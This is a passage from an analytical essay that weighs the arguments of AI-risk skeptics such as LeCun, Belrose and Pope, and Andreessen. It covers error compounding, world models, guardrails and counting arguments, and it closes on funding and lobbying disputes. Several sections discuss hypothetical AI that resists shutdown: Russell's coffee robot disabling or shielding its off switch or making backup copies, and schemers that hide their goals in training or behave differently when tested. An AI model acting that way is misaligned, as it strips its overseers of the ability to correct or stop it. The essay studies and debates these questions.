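LeCun's other calculation concerns the way language models write. They are *autoregressive*, meaning that they produce one token, add it to the text so far, and use the result to choose the next token. In posts collected on a Japanese page of notes, *Autoregressive LLMs Always Go Wrong*, he let *e* stand for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

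P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Since 1 − e is less than 1, this falls exponentially as the answer gets longer:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training lowers *e*, but the table shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth only makes an answer ten times as long equally reliable. LeCun wrote that training could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and that solving it would require models that are no longer autoregressive but still fluent. In slides for a talk at New York University, he called autoregressive models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

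The algebra is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun states the independence assumption in his slides, and he told Fridman that it was "a very strong assumption".

One error can lead to others. A model that wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, for example, may go on to analyse the chess position without it. But a model can also correct an earlier mistake. Fridman asked whether the training data might pull answers back towards the truth. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but never the enormous range of unusual ones. He mentioned prompts that had produced nonsense because they included a string of random characters or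 a few words swapped into another language. These examples show that models fail on unfamiliar questions, but not that a long answer to a familiar question must go wrong.

The result is very different if the system can recover from mistakes. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each step, a system on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, as before, and a system off track has a 10% chance of getting back. In the long run, it will be on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, however long the answer is. The intermediate text will contain mistakes, but for most purposes only the final answer needs to be right.

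A model is much more likely to recover from an error if a checker can reject the bad step and have the model try again. Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the length of the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, at 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the Lean community had verified the proof. Under LeCun's formula, a correct text of that length would be almost impossible.

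What counts as an error is also unclear, because most questions have many good answers. In a discussion of the post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant objected that text can drift away from the training data and still be coherent and true.

LeCun also told Fridman that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, so it cannot use more on a harder question, as a person would. He acknowledged that the total grows with the number of tokens in the answer. Developers soon used this by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so that harder problems receive more computation. LeCun had predicted that systems would learn to plan their answers within a few years, with a design "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. Models did learn to plan their answers, but they still write one token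 at a time.

He accepts that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best. He told Manyika that these "are no longer pure LLMs" and that their search is very primitive. This definition lets him keep saying that pure language models are doomed, but the claim no longer covers systems that write, check and revise their own work.

### World models as the alternative

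LeCun wants to replace next-token prediction with a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which is motivated by the difficulty of predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. If a camera pans across a room, a system might expect to see a wall and a lamp, but it can't know the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that his group at Meta had spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn about the world by predicting pixels, and that the approach had essentially failed.

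A JEPA predicts an abstract description of what comes next in a video and does not try to predict details like the carpet. Let *x* be the first half of a video and *y* the second half. A neural network called the encoder, *f*, turns each half into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, the predictor *g*, predicts *f(y)* from *f(x)*. Training adjusts both networks to make *g(f(x))* as close as possible to *f(y)*. Since nothing forces *f* to keep details that *g* cannot predict, *f* can discard them. When the video shows trees on a windy day, the description might record that leaves are moving but not where each leaf goes.

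LeCun argues that science works the same way. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without using the positions of individual molecules. The movements of the planets looked bizarre until astronomers described them as orbits around the Sun.

The main technical difficulty is collapse. If *f* gives the same output for every input, *g* always predicts it perfectly and the system learns nothing. One remedy is to train the system to give different descriptions to pairs of differing images. LeCun's group has preferred newer methods that don't use such pairs, including one that trains only the branch of the network receiving the incomplete image.

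To turn a JEPA into a world model, developers also give the predictor an action, such as turning a steering wheel ten degrees to the right. The predictor then uses the present state of the world and the action to predict the state at the next moment. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing the sequence whose result comes closest to its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations themselves, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn them from video.

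The approach has produced some results. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories where no training data had been collected, picking up objects and putting them down in the right place. This is planning in the physical world, though far short of what a cat does.

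Longer plans need several levels of detail. Somebody travelling from New York to Paris breaks the trip into smaller steps, such as getting to the airport, finding a taxi and standing up, without planning every muscle movement beforehand. LeCun told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to discover such levels for itself. He agreed that a language model could write the higher levels of a plan if it had seen similar plans, with something like a JEPA handling the movements. On that view, language models are one component of a more capable system, a milder claim than his advice to researchers not to work on them.

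He has staked his career on the stronger claim. Dina writes that AMI Labs, the company he started after leaving Meta, reportedly raised $1 billion. In an April 2026 talk covered by Brown University (2026), he called language models essentially a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. He may be right that a system that understands the physical world will need a different design, and success in mathematics would not refute that.

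LeCun's research programme is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the house-cat post. Two months before writing it, he told Fridman that he could see "a path towards potentially human-level intelligence", with systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, the four abilities on his list. He was already describing an architecture in enough detail for others to study how to control it. He could fairly reply that promising ideas are not yet a design, but he had asked only for the beginning of a hint of one.

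### Similar claims and a narrower cat

Other advocates have defended open release by playing down what language models can do. In July 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded to fears about AI that could think for itself by telling BBC radio that the models his company was giving away were in many ways "quite stupid". That was a reasonable description of Llama 2, which Meta had just released, but it applied only to that generation of models and could not justify releasing later ones.

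That December, Jeremy Howard said that language models "are not a path to ASI", or artificial superintelligence (quoted in Willison, 2023). He thought almost everybody agreed, even Altman. He described the models as flexible, fuzzy search engines over compressed data, which were very useful but lacked the ability to plan. Howard's diagnosis matches LeCun's. Both are claims about the design of language models rather than about when ASI will arrive, so a sufficiently capable language model could prove them wrong.

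LeCun's wording has narrowed. In 2023 he said that AI lacked the intelligence of a dog or a cat, and in May 2024 he said that nobody had a hint of a design for "a system" smarter than a house cat. Both statements covered all kinds of AI. In early 2026 he told Manyika that current systems do not come close to animals, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". In July 2026 he said that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat.

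LeCun made a further exception in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Korean-language report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), he said that current AI merely replays knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Both fields depend heavily on reasoning, which he had listed in 2024 among the abilities AI lacked.

LeCun's conclusion has not changed. He said in Seoul that AI taking over the world is only science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Earlier that month, he told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping people out. The narrower claim supports that conclusion less than the original. If AI were less capable than a cat at everything, nobody would need to plan for losing control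 of it. A system that cannot load a dishwasher but writes excellent software is harder to dismiss, because an AI that tried to escape its operators would begin on computers, where software skills matter more than physical ones.

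## The argument that AI can be kept under control by design

LeCun and some other open-model advocates also argue that people would stay in charge of even very capable AI, because people decide how it works. This argument could hold even if LeCun is wrong about how far AI is from human intelligence. He applies it to a kind of machine nobody has built yet, while Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, apply it to the methods companies use to train AI today.

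### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun begins by separating intelligence from motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, he and Zador compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win a fight but do not make it want to fight. They wrote that because AI did not evolve, its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

LeCun has used examples from people and animals to argue that intelligence does not entail a desire to dominate. If the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, he told the Financial Times in 2023, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful (Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). He told TIME that orangutans are smart but have no desire to dominate anybody, because they are not a social species. The 2019 article gave a more qualified account, in which male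 orangutans sometimes fight over females.

This is a good answer to the idea that a machine would start to crave power once it became clever enough, but Russell does not hold that idea, and his argument for concern does not need it. The orangutans also show why the absence of a wish to dominate is limited comfort. All three orangutan species are critically endangered, largely because people who had no wish to dominate them cleared their forests for timber and farmland.

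LeCun expects people to keep setting the goals. Even if AI systems become better than humans at research, he told Manyika, "we will still be their boss" (LeCun and Manyika), much as a professor directs students who may be smarter. But students also have careers, consciences and laws to consider, whereas an AI would defer to its boss only if its designers had managed to make it do so.

### The robot that fetches coffee

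Instrumental convergence is the main objection to LeCun's first step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the term *instrumental goals* for things that matter only as steps towards a final goal. Their examples are staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals.

Russell put this in mathematical form with the example of a coffee-fetching robot in his 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, which is reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability *p* that somebody will switch it off on the way. Suppose it can also press a button that disables that person first. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it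 doesn't, so pressing the button is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero.

LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he wrote, but nobody leaves out the brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for disabling a person. Pressing the button then brings 1 − *c*, so the robot presses it only if *c* is smaller than *p*. If the chance of a shutdown is 5%, a penalty of 0.1 is enough.

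Zador thought that attacking people would rarely be the robot's best plan, because they might retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that designers were trying to avoid this too. A robot that shielded its switch would hurt nobody and so incur no penalty, but people could no longer stop it. Its designers would also have to penalise locked doors, backup copies on other computers and any other way the robot might find to avoid shutdown.

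LeCun also observed that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a task with a clear end, but another participant had asked about an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones. That may be true of animals, but in a machine that calculates the best action for a fixed objective, an instrumental goal is as strong as the expected reward it adds, which in the coffee example is *p*.

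He also wanted a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved. A machine that pursues only its present objective has a reason to resist this, since it will achieve less of that objective after the change. LeCun answered that controlling machines would be much easier than controlling humans, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. They can do so only if the machine does not prevent it, so designers have to solve the problem of resistance before they can rely on corrections.

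The coffee example is a proof about machines that search for the best way to achieve a fixed objective. Russell (2023), in testimony to the US Senate, called building such machines the "standard model" of AI. In the 2019 debate, LeCun objected that developers trained existing systems in advance to meet an objective, and that the systems then carried out their task without using it. This is a fair objection to applying the proof directly to language models, which do not calculate the best action for an explicit objective each time they produce a word, but LeCun's proposed replacement for them does make such a calculation.

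### How objective-driven AI would choose

LeCun calls his proposal *objective-driven AI*. It would use a world model to plan, and fixed *guardrails* would limit the plans it could choose. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, described how it would decide what to do:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a possible sequence of actions.
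3. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail costs measure how unsafe each predicted state is.
5. The system looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

If *s₁* to *sₙ* are the predicted states, *T* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost, the system minimises

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

For a robot fetching coffee, *T* would be low if the coffee reached the right person, and *G* would be high if the robot knocked somebody over on the way. When a plan has several levels of detail, guardrails apply at every level.

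LeCun contrasts this with fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make language models less likely to give bad answers. An unusual prompt can still produce a bad answer from a fine-tuned model. An objective-driven system would apply its guardrails to every decision, including decisions in situations unlike any in its training. Before the system acted, engineers might also be able to inspect the consequences it predicted. These would be advantages over current models if the guardrails worked.

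### Guardrails that mean what people intended

LeCun told TIME that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that violated its guardrails, and that designing them was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The comparison raises the problem of loopholes. Swoboda and colleagues recall the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly what he had asked for, and then found that he could not eat.

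LeCun's 2022 paper on the design does not specify the guardrails, according to Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. A rule against hurting people would need a way to calculate how much a predicted future would hurt them. Designers would probably train a neural network on examples to estimate this. The planner would then search for actions with a low estimate, and it could find harmful actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

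Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine something similar at a hospital. An AI proposes many plans for an operation, and another network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of proposals grows, they expect the system to favour absurd plans, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue from this that optimising for an internal objective need not produce an AI that schemes for power. But the example also shows how searching through many plans can defeat a safety measure that works on ordinary ones.

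The guardrails would also depend on the world model. LeCun wants world models to leave out details that they cannot predict, but a guardrail cannot penalise a harm that the model leaves out. Planning for the worst case, which the slides suggest is possible, would help only with outcomes that the model can represent.

Designers would then have to decide how much weight to give safety. If a guardrail is one factor among several, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If it forbids any risk of injury, the system may be unable to do anything useful, because even driving to a shop carries some risk. People settle such questions with judgement and exceptions, which are hard to write as a formula.

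Facebook was a real example in the 2019 debate. LeCun, who worked there, pointed out that the company had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He considered this ordinary correction of an objective with bad side effects. Russell answered that the case proved his point, since intelligent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Facebook had made the mistake Russell described, but was able to correct it, partly because its software did nothing to prevent the change.

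Russell also thinks safety should come from design, but he would not give the machine a fixed objective. He wants it to be uncertain about what people value, so that it avoids changing parts of the world whose importance is unclear. LeCun agreed in the debate that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change. By 2024 he was describing the guardrails as "immutable". LeCun's two positions are compatible if the designers can change a guardrail but the machine cannot.

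With open weights, however, anyone who downloads an objective-driven system along with its code could delete a guardrail or reverse its sign. That might be easier than retraining a language model, because the guardrail would be a separate part.

### Learning from crashes

LeCun does not expect engineers to get all this right at the first attempt. Speaking to TIME, he compared a superintelligent AI that immediately escapes control to an untested jet carrying a thousand people across the Atlantic, and said nobody would be so stupid. He said airliners took decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering" to become very safe. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

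The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what such learning requires. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split, which showed that fatigue had weakened it. They could learn from the crashes because each one killed only the people on board, the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft, and the metal behaved in the tank as it had in the air.

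AI might not meet these conditions. The signers of the extinction statement feared a failure too large to study afterwards, and nobody could withdraw the copies of an open model from use the way regulators ground aircraft. A capable AI, unlike metal, might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. LeCun's comparison works well for local, visible failures, such as a delivery robot running into people.

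*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that companies will spend more on safety as they use AI for more critical tasks, but argues that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. LeCun said in a session covered by Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, and again compared its safety to that of aeroplanes. If that timeline is right, engineers will have much less time to make AI safe than they had with airliners.

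### Defensive AI

LeCun proposed using defensive AI to stop any dangerous machine that escaped control. He wrote in the 2019 debate that an AI designed only to neutralise a rogue one "will win every time", given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared defensive AI to a police force with authority over machines but not over people.

A specialised system may well win a contest whose rules both sides know. But a defender must first notice the attack and identify the attacker, and it may have to protect many targets while the attacker needs to hit only one. LeCun pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent. He meant that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable, but the example also shows that an attacker can succeed against a more intelligent defender.

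The defensive AI would also need an objective that matched its designers' intentions. Bengio took this to be one of Russell's worries, since a defender with the wrong objective would be a dangerous, armed machine. LeCun's proposal therefore could add protection once people know how to build a trustworthy defender, but it does not include a method for building one.

### "AI is easy to control"

In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* gives Pope's estimate for "pure AI doom" as below 1%. The essay's argument, which Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, relies on comparing AI with people.

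Belrose and Pope reason that if crude methods usually work on people, the more precise methods available to AI developers should work better on AI. Parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside, with rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can read and change every weight in a network. They train it with *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's performance and then adjusts all the weights to improve it. Developers also control everything the AI sees, and they can erase its memory and repeat an experiment exactly.

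They apply this to the fear that an AI might behave well in training while secretly planning to kill people. Such a plan would occupy circuits that could otherwise improve the AI's performance, so they expect gradient descent to remove the plan and repurpose the circuits.

Passages in Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* add two more steps to the argument. The first is that moral values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, so an AI should learn them early and then want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful. The second is that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next.

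Byrnes accepts that developers have this access, but he does not think it amounts to understanding. He argues that aeroplane designers can probably explain quite quickly why a plane tends to tilt in thin air, whereas it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" when one expected "banana". In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, similarly finds hope in developers having the weights, but thinks research into what the weights mean is too slow.

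Byrnes also doubts the comparison with children. He thinks children become kind mainly because evolution gave them social drives, and much less because of their upbringing. Nobody knows how to write those drives into a machine. If he is right, the success of ordinary parents is poor evidence that stronger training methods would give an AI good motives.

Samin, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thinks gradient descent might not remove an AI's secret plan. An AI with some unrelated goal could understand that it must score well in training to achieve that goal later. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without any pressure to change the goal. Belrose and Pope have a plausible reply, since keeping a secret uses some of the network's capacity and should therefore reduce its performance. Experiments are needed to find out by how much, and whether training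 would remove the plan before the AI learned to hide it well.

Knowing what people value is also different from caring about it. Soares expects AI to predict human wishes easily but to care about things that match those wishes only under the conditions it was trained in. He compares this to humans, who invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for having descendants. Samin objects to using each generation of AI to control the next, arguing that success with AI less capable than people is weak evidence that the method will work on AI more capable than its overseers.

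The two defences of controllability apply to different machines:

| | LeCun | Belrose and Pope |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Objective-driven systems, not yet built | Networks that developers train and adjust directly, including today's |
| Source of control | Guardrails that apply to every decision | Training that changes the weights |
| View of language models | "Not controllable" | Easier to control than people |
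| Main gap | Nobody has shown how to write the guardrails | Success so far may not carry over to AI smarter than its overseers |

LeCun's slides contradict Belrose and Pope about language models, so an advocate cannot simply combine their arguments. Byrnes argues that Belrose and Pope's essay would not apply if developers trained powerful future AI very differently. His example is a system that, like a brain, keeps learning as it works. Each experiment would change it, so researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly. Belrose replied that her argument covers any AI whose developers can directly adjust its workings to align it. That would include many possible designs, although the essay's evidence came from language models.

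Even an easy method of control helps only if people use it. Byrnes expects that some people would deliberately build an AI with strong goals of its own, for profit, for fame or just to see what happened. Open weights make this more likely, because anyone who downloads a model gets the access that Belrose and Pope find reassuring. As AI becomes easier to control, there is less reason to fear that it will act against everyone's wishes, but its behaviour depends more on who has a copy.

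### Counting possible goals

In their 2024 essay, Belrose and Pope addressed the *counting argument* for expecting *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined the argument in a 2023 report. On this argument, an AI that honestly does what training rewards needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since behaving well in training would help it gain power later. Possible schemers therefore far outnumber possible honest AIs, so training should be expected to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

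Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. They took a network trained on 992 addition problems using numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting the 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these give wrong answers to most of the other problems. We would expect the network to fail on problems it has not seen if we went by counting alone, but in practice networks learn to add.

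Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training started among many such bad solutions and still reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples. Training therefore favours some solutions over others, rather than reaching whichever kind is most numerous.

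They also question whether an AI has a goal stored separately from its habits of behaviour. In their view, people attribute goals to an AI to summarise what it does, and developers can predict those goals from the behaviour in its training data. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes replied that a proper count gives more weight to simple solutions. Addition is simpler than a list of 100 million unrelated answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it does not rule out scheming, because a harmful goal can be simple too. He added that a network that has not learned to add gives wrong answers when tested on new problems, while a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its real goal.

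Another participant cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video-game agent. In training, the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. The result supports both sides, since the agent learned the wrong goal but a small change in training corrected it. The researchers could make that change because they could see the agent's mistake, whereas a scheming AI would try to hide its goal.

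*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes this kind of argument as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope showed that training can supply such a reason, so a count of possible goals is, alone, weak evidence that AI will scheme. Their figure of 0.1% also requires evidence that training favours honest goals over hidden ones even when both produce the same behaviour, which success at addition cannot provide.

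## The argument that alarm serves companies and a movement

If a takeover by AI is as far-fetched as Andreessen, LeCun and Ng believe, they need to explain why so many people who know the technology warn of one. One explanation is that leading laboratories exaggerate the danger so that governments will regulate smaller rivals and open models out of the market. The other is that wealthy effective altruists, for ideological reasons, fund a movement that spreads fear of AI.

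### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* bases the commercial explanation on a model that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed 40 years earlier. American Baptists campaigned for laws against alcohol because they thought it sinful. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from those laws because they shut down legal competitors. In the essay, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

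Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. He does not separate the law's effect from other causes of their growth, such as several banks' purchases of failing rivals in 2008.

Andreessen writes that bootleggers use Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so the model can be used to predict who will profit from a rule, but not whether the rule is needed. In the essay, published on a16z's website, he also concedes that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives, though he then does so at length. He suggests that AI developers who warn of catastrophe are boasting about the importance of their work, and he calls AI risk a cult in the tradition of groups that await the apocalypse.

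In July 2023 he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". Fortune (2023) reported that his firm declined to give examples of the companies he meant.

### Naming the laboratories

In a post on 29 October 2023, quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. But he wrote in the same post, reproduced by DailyAI, that the scientists Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research, which would make them Baptists in Andreessen's terms. The investor Bill Gurley had made a similar accusation against the leading companies in a talk that September, covered by Fortune (2023), saying they spoke ill of open source because "they know it's their biggest threat".

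Ng's October 2024 letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, gives the fullest list of incentives to raise alarm about AI. He argues that companies can use fear to burden their competitors with regulation, and that entrepreneurs can attract investors by suggesting that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also says that frightening claims bring easy publicity and let a company or politician pose as the saviour, and that safety laws create customers for businesses that help developers comply with them.

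Ng also describes how people could become alarmist without being dishonest. Someone gives a mild warning, receives attention and praise, and gives a stronger one. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with their public position. This explanation is plausible, but it applies just as well to people who reassure the public. Ng had been comparing fear of AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars since 2015, and LeCun has been calling the fears baseless for years. Many who repeat Ng's argument leave out his closing caution that motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

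Some critics who want more regulation make nearly the opposite accusation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, which governments were about to regulate. He contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into whether smoking was harmful. He has no evidence of coordination and thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked.

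Kayser-Bril thinks alarm helps companies escape regulation, while Andreessen thinks it helps them obtain regulation. Both could be right, since a company could want strict rules for future models and none for its present products. But if critics treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of a selfish motive, nothing a company does can disprove the charge. Andreessen likewise complains that people who believe in the danger cannot say what would prove them wrong.

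### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The ideological explanation reached the White House in November 2025, when Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She puts the total above $1 billion and calls the movement top-down.

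Her arithmetic appears in a post copied in *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries had totals of $500 million and $883 million. She added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which both had left out, bringing the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021 and makes up between two-fifths and three-fifths of the new total, depending on which summary is used. It is the amount the institute received, much of which it had not yet spent.

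In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work, acknowledged that it and Moskovitz's foundation account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropy in the field, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work, citing a total of $9–15 billion for 2023. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, less than LeCun's start-up reportedly raised.

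Some of this money pays for persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online videos and other media. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for one YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn about 8,000. Another video maker said that his film about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and that it then reached 10 million views. These examples support Sacks's complaint that some warnings are sensational and that donors subsidise them.

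Other grants pay for work that could reassure people as easily as alarm them. Coefficient Giving lists grants for a test of AI's hacking skills, public data on the growth of computing power, and software that checks whether AI-written code is correct. A model can do badly on a hacking test, and the funder does not decide the score.

Sacks's claim about public opinion has less support. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The countries differ in many other ways, so the polls can't establish the cause. If the donors had created Americans' distrust, Americans would probably share the donors' main fear. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns,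 below jobs and human relationships. Weiss-Blatt's research supports Sacks's account of where the money came from, but her own newsletter, as listed by Reletter, described years of messages about human extinction that had "failed to resonate", which contradicts his claim about the money's effect.

Some critics think effective altruists are too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026) makes this argument in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many safety advocates were too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt the companies.

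These ties could soon be much stronger. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, mostly in the companies' own shares. A fall in AI share prices would leave less money for examining AI. Charities that rely on this wealth would have a financial reason to avoid harming the companies, which is the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

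### LeCun's attacks on Amodei

LeCun used both explanations against Amodei in autumn 2026. In an interview with Forlini published on 1 October, he called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in AI laboratories suffered from a "paranoia" that led to poor decisions. He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but LeCun said he was "totally into it" and "completely deluded".

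On 22 November LeCun shared a video of Amodei warning the US Senate in July 2023 that a company loses control of a model once it releases it openly. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post, in which LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and repeated his 2023 comparison with the Ottoman ban on printing. Below the post he described Amodei's circle as a messianic cult, according to the Chinese-language report *Turing Award Winner Takes Aim at Anthropic's Head* (Guancha, 2026).

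The October and November accusations are in tension, because a deluded Amodei would believe his warnings, while one who invented the danger to get open models banned need not. He could believe in the danger and also enjoy the power that his belief gives him, but then his wish for power would not show that he is exaggerating. LeCun also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that such talk attracts investors.

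The GPT-2 episode gives LeCun some support, since Amodei led OpenAI's research at the time of that false alarm. Guancha reports that Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. But OpenAI cited that result when it released the full model. An organisation trying to get open models banned is unlikely to have published both the model and evidence that its text was little more convincing than the smaller version's.

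### Who lobbied for which rules

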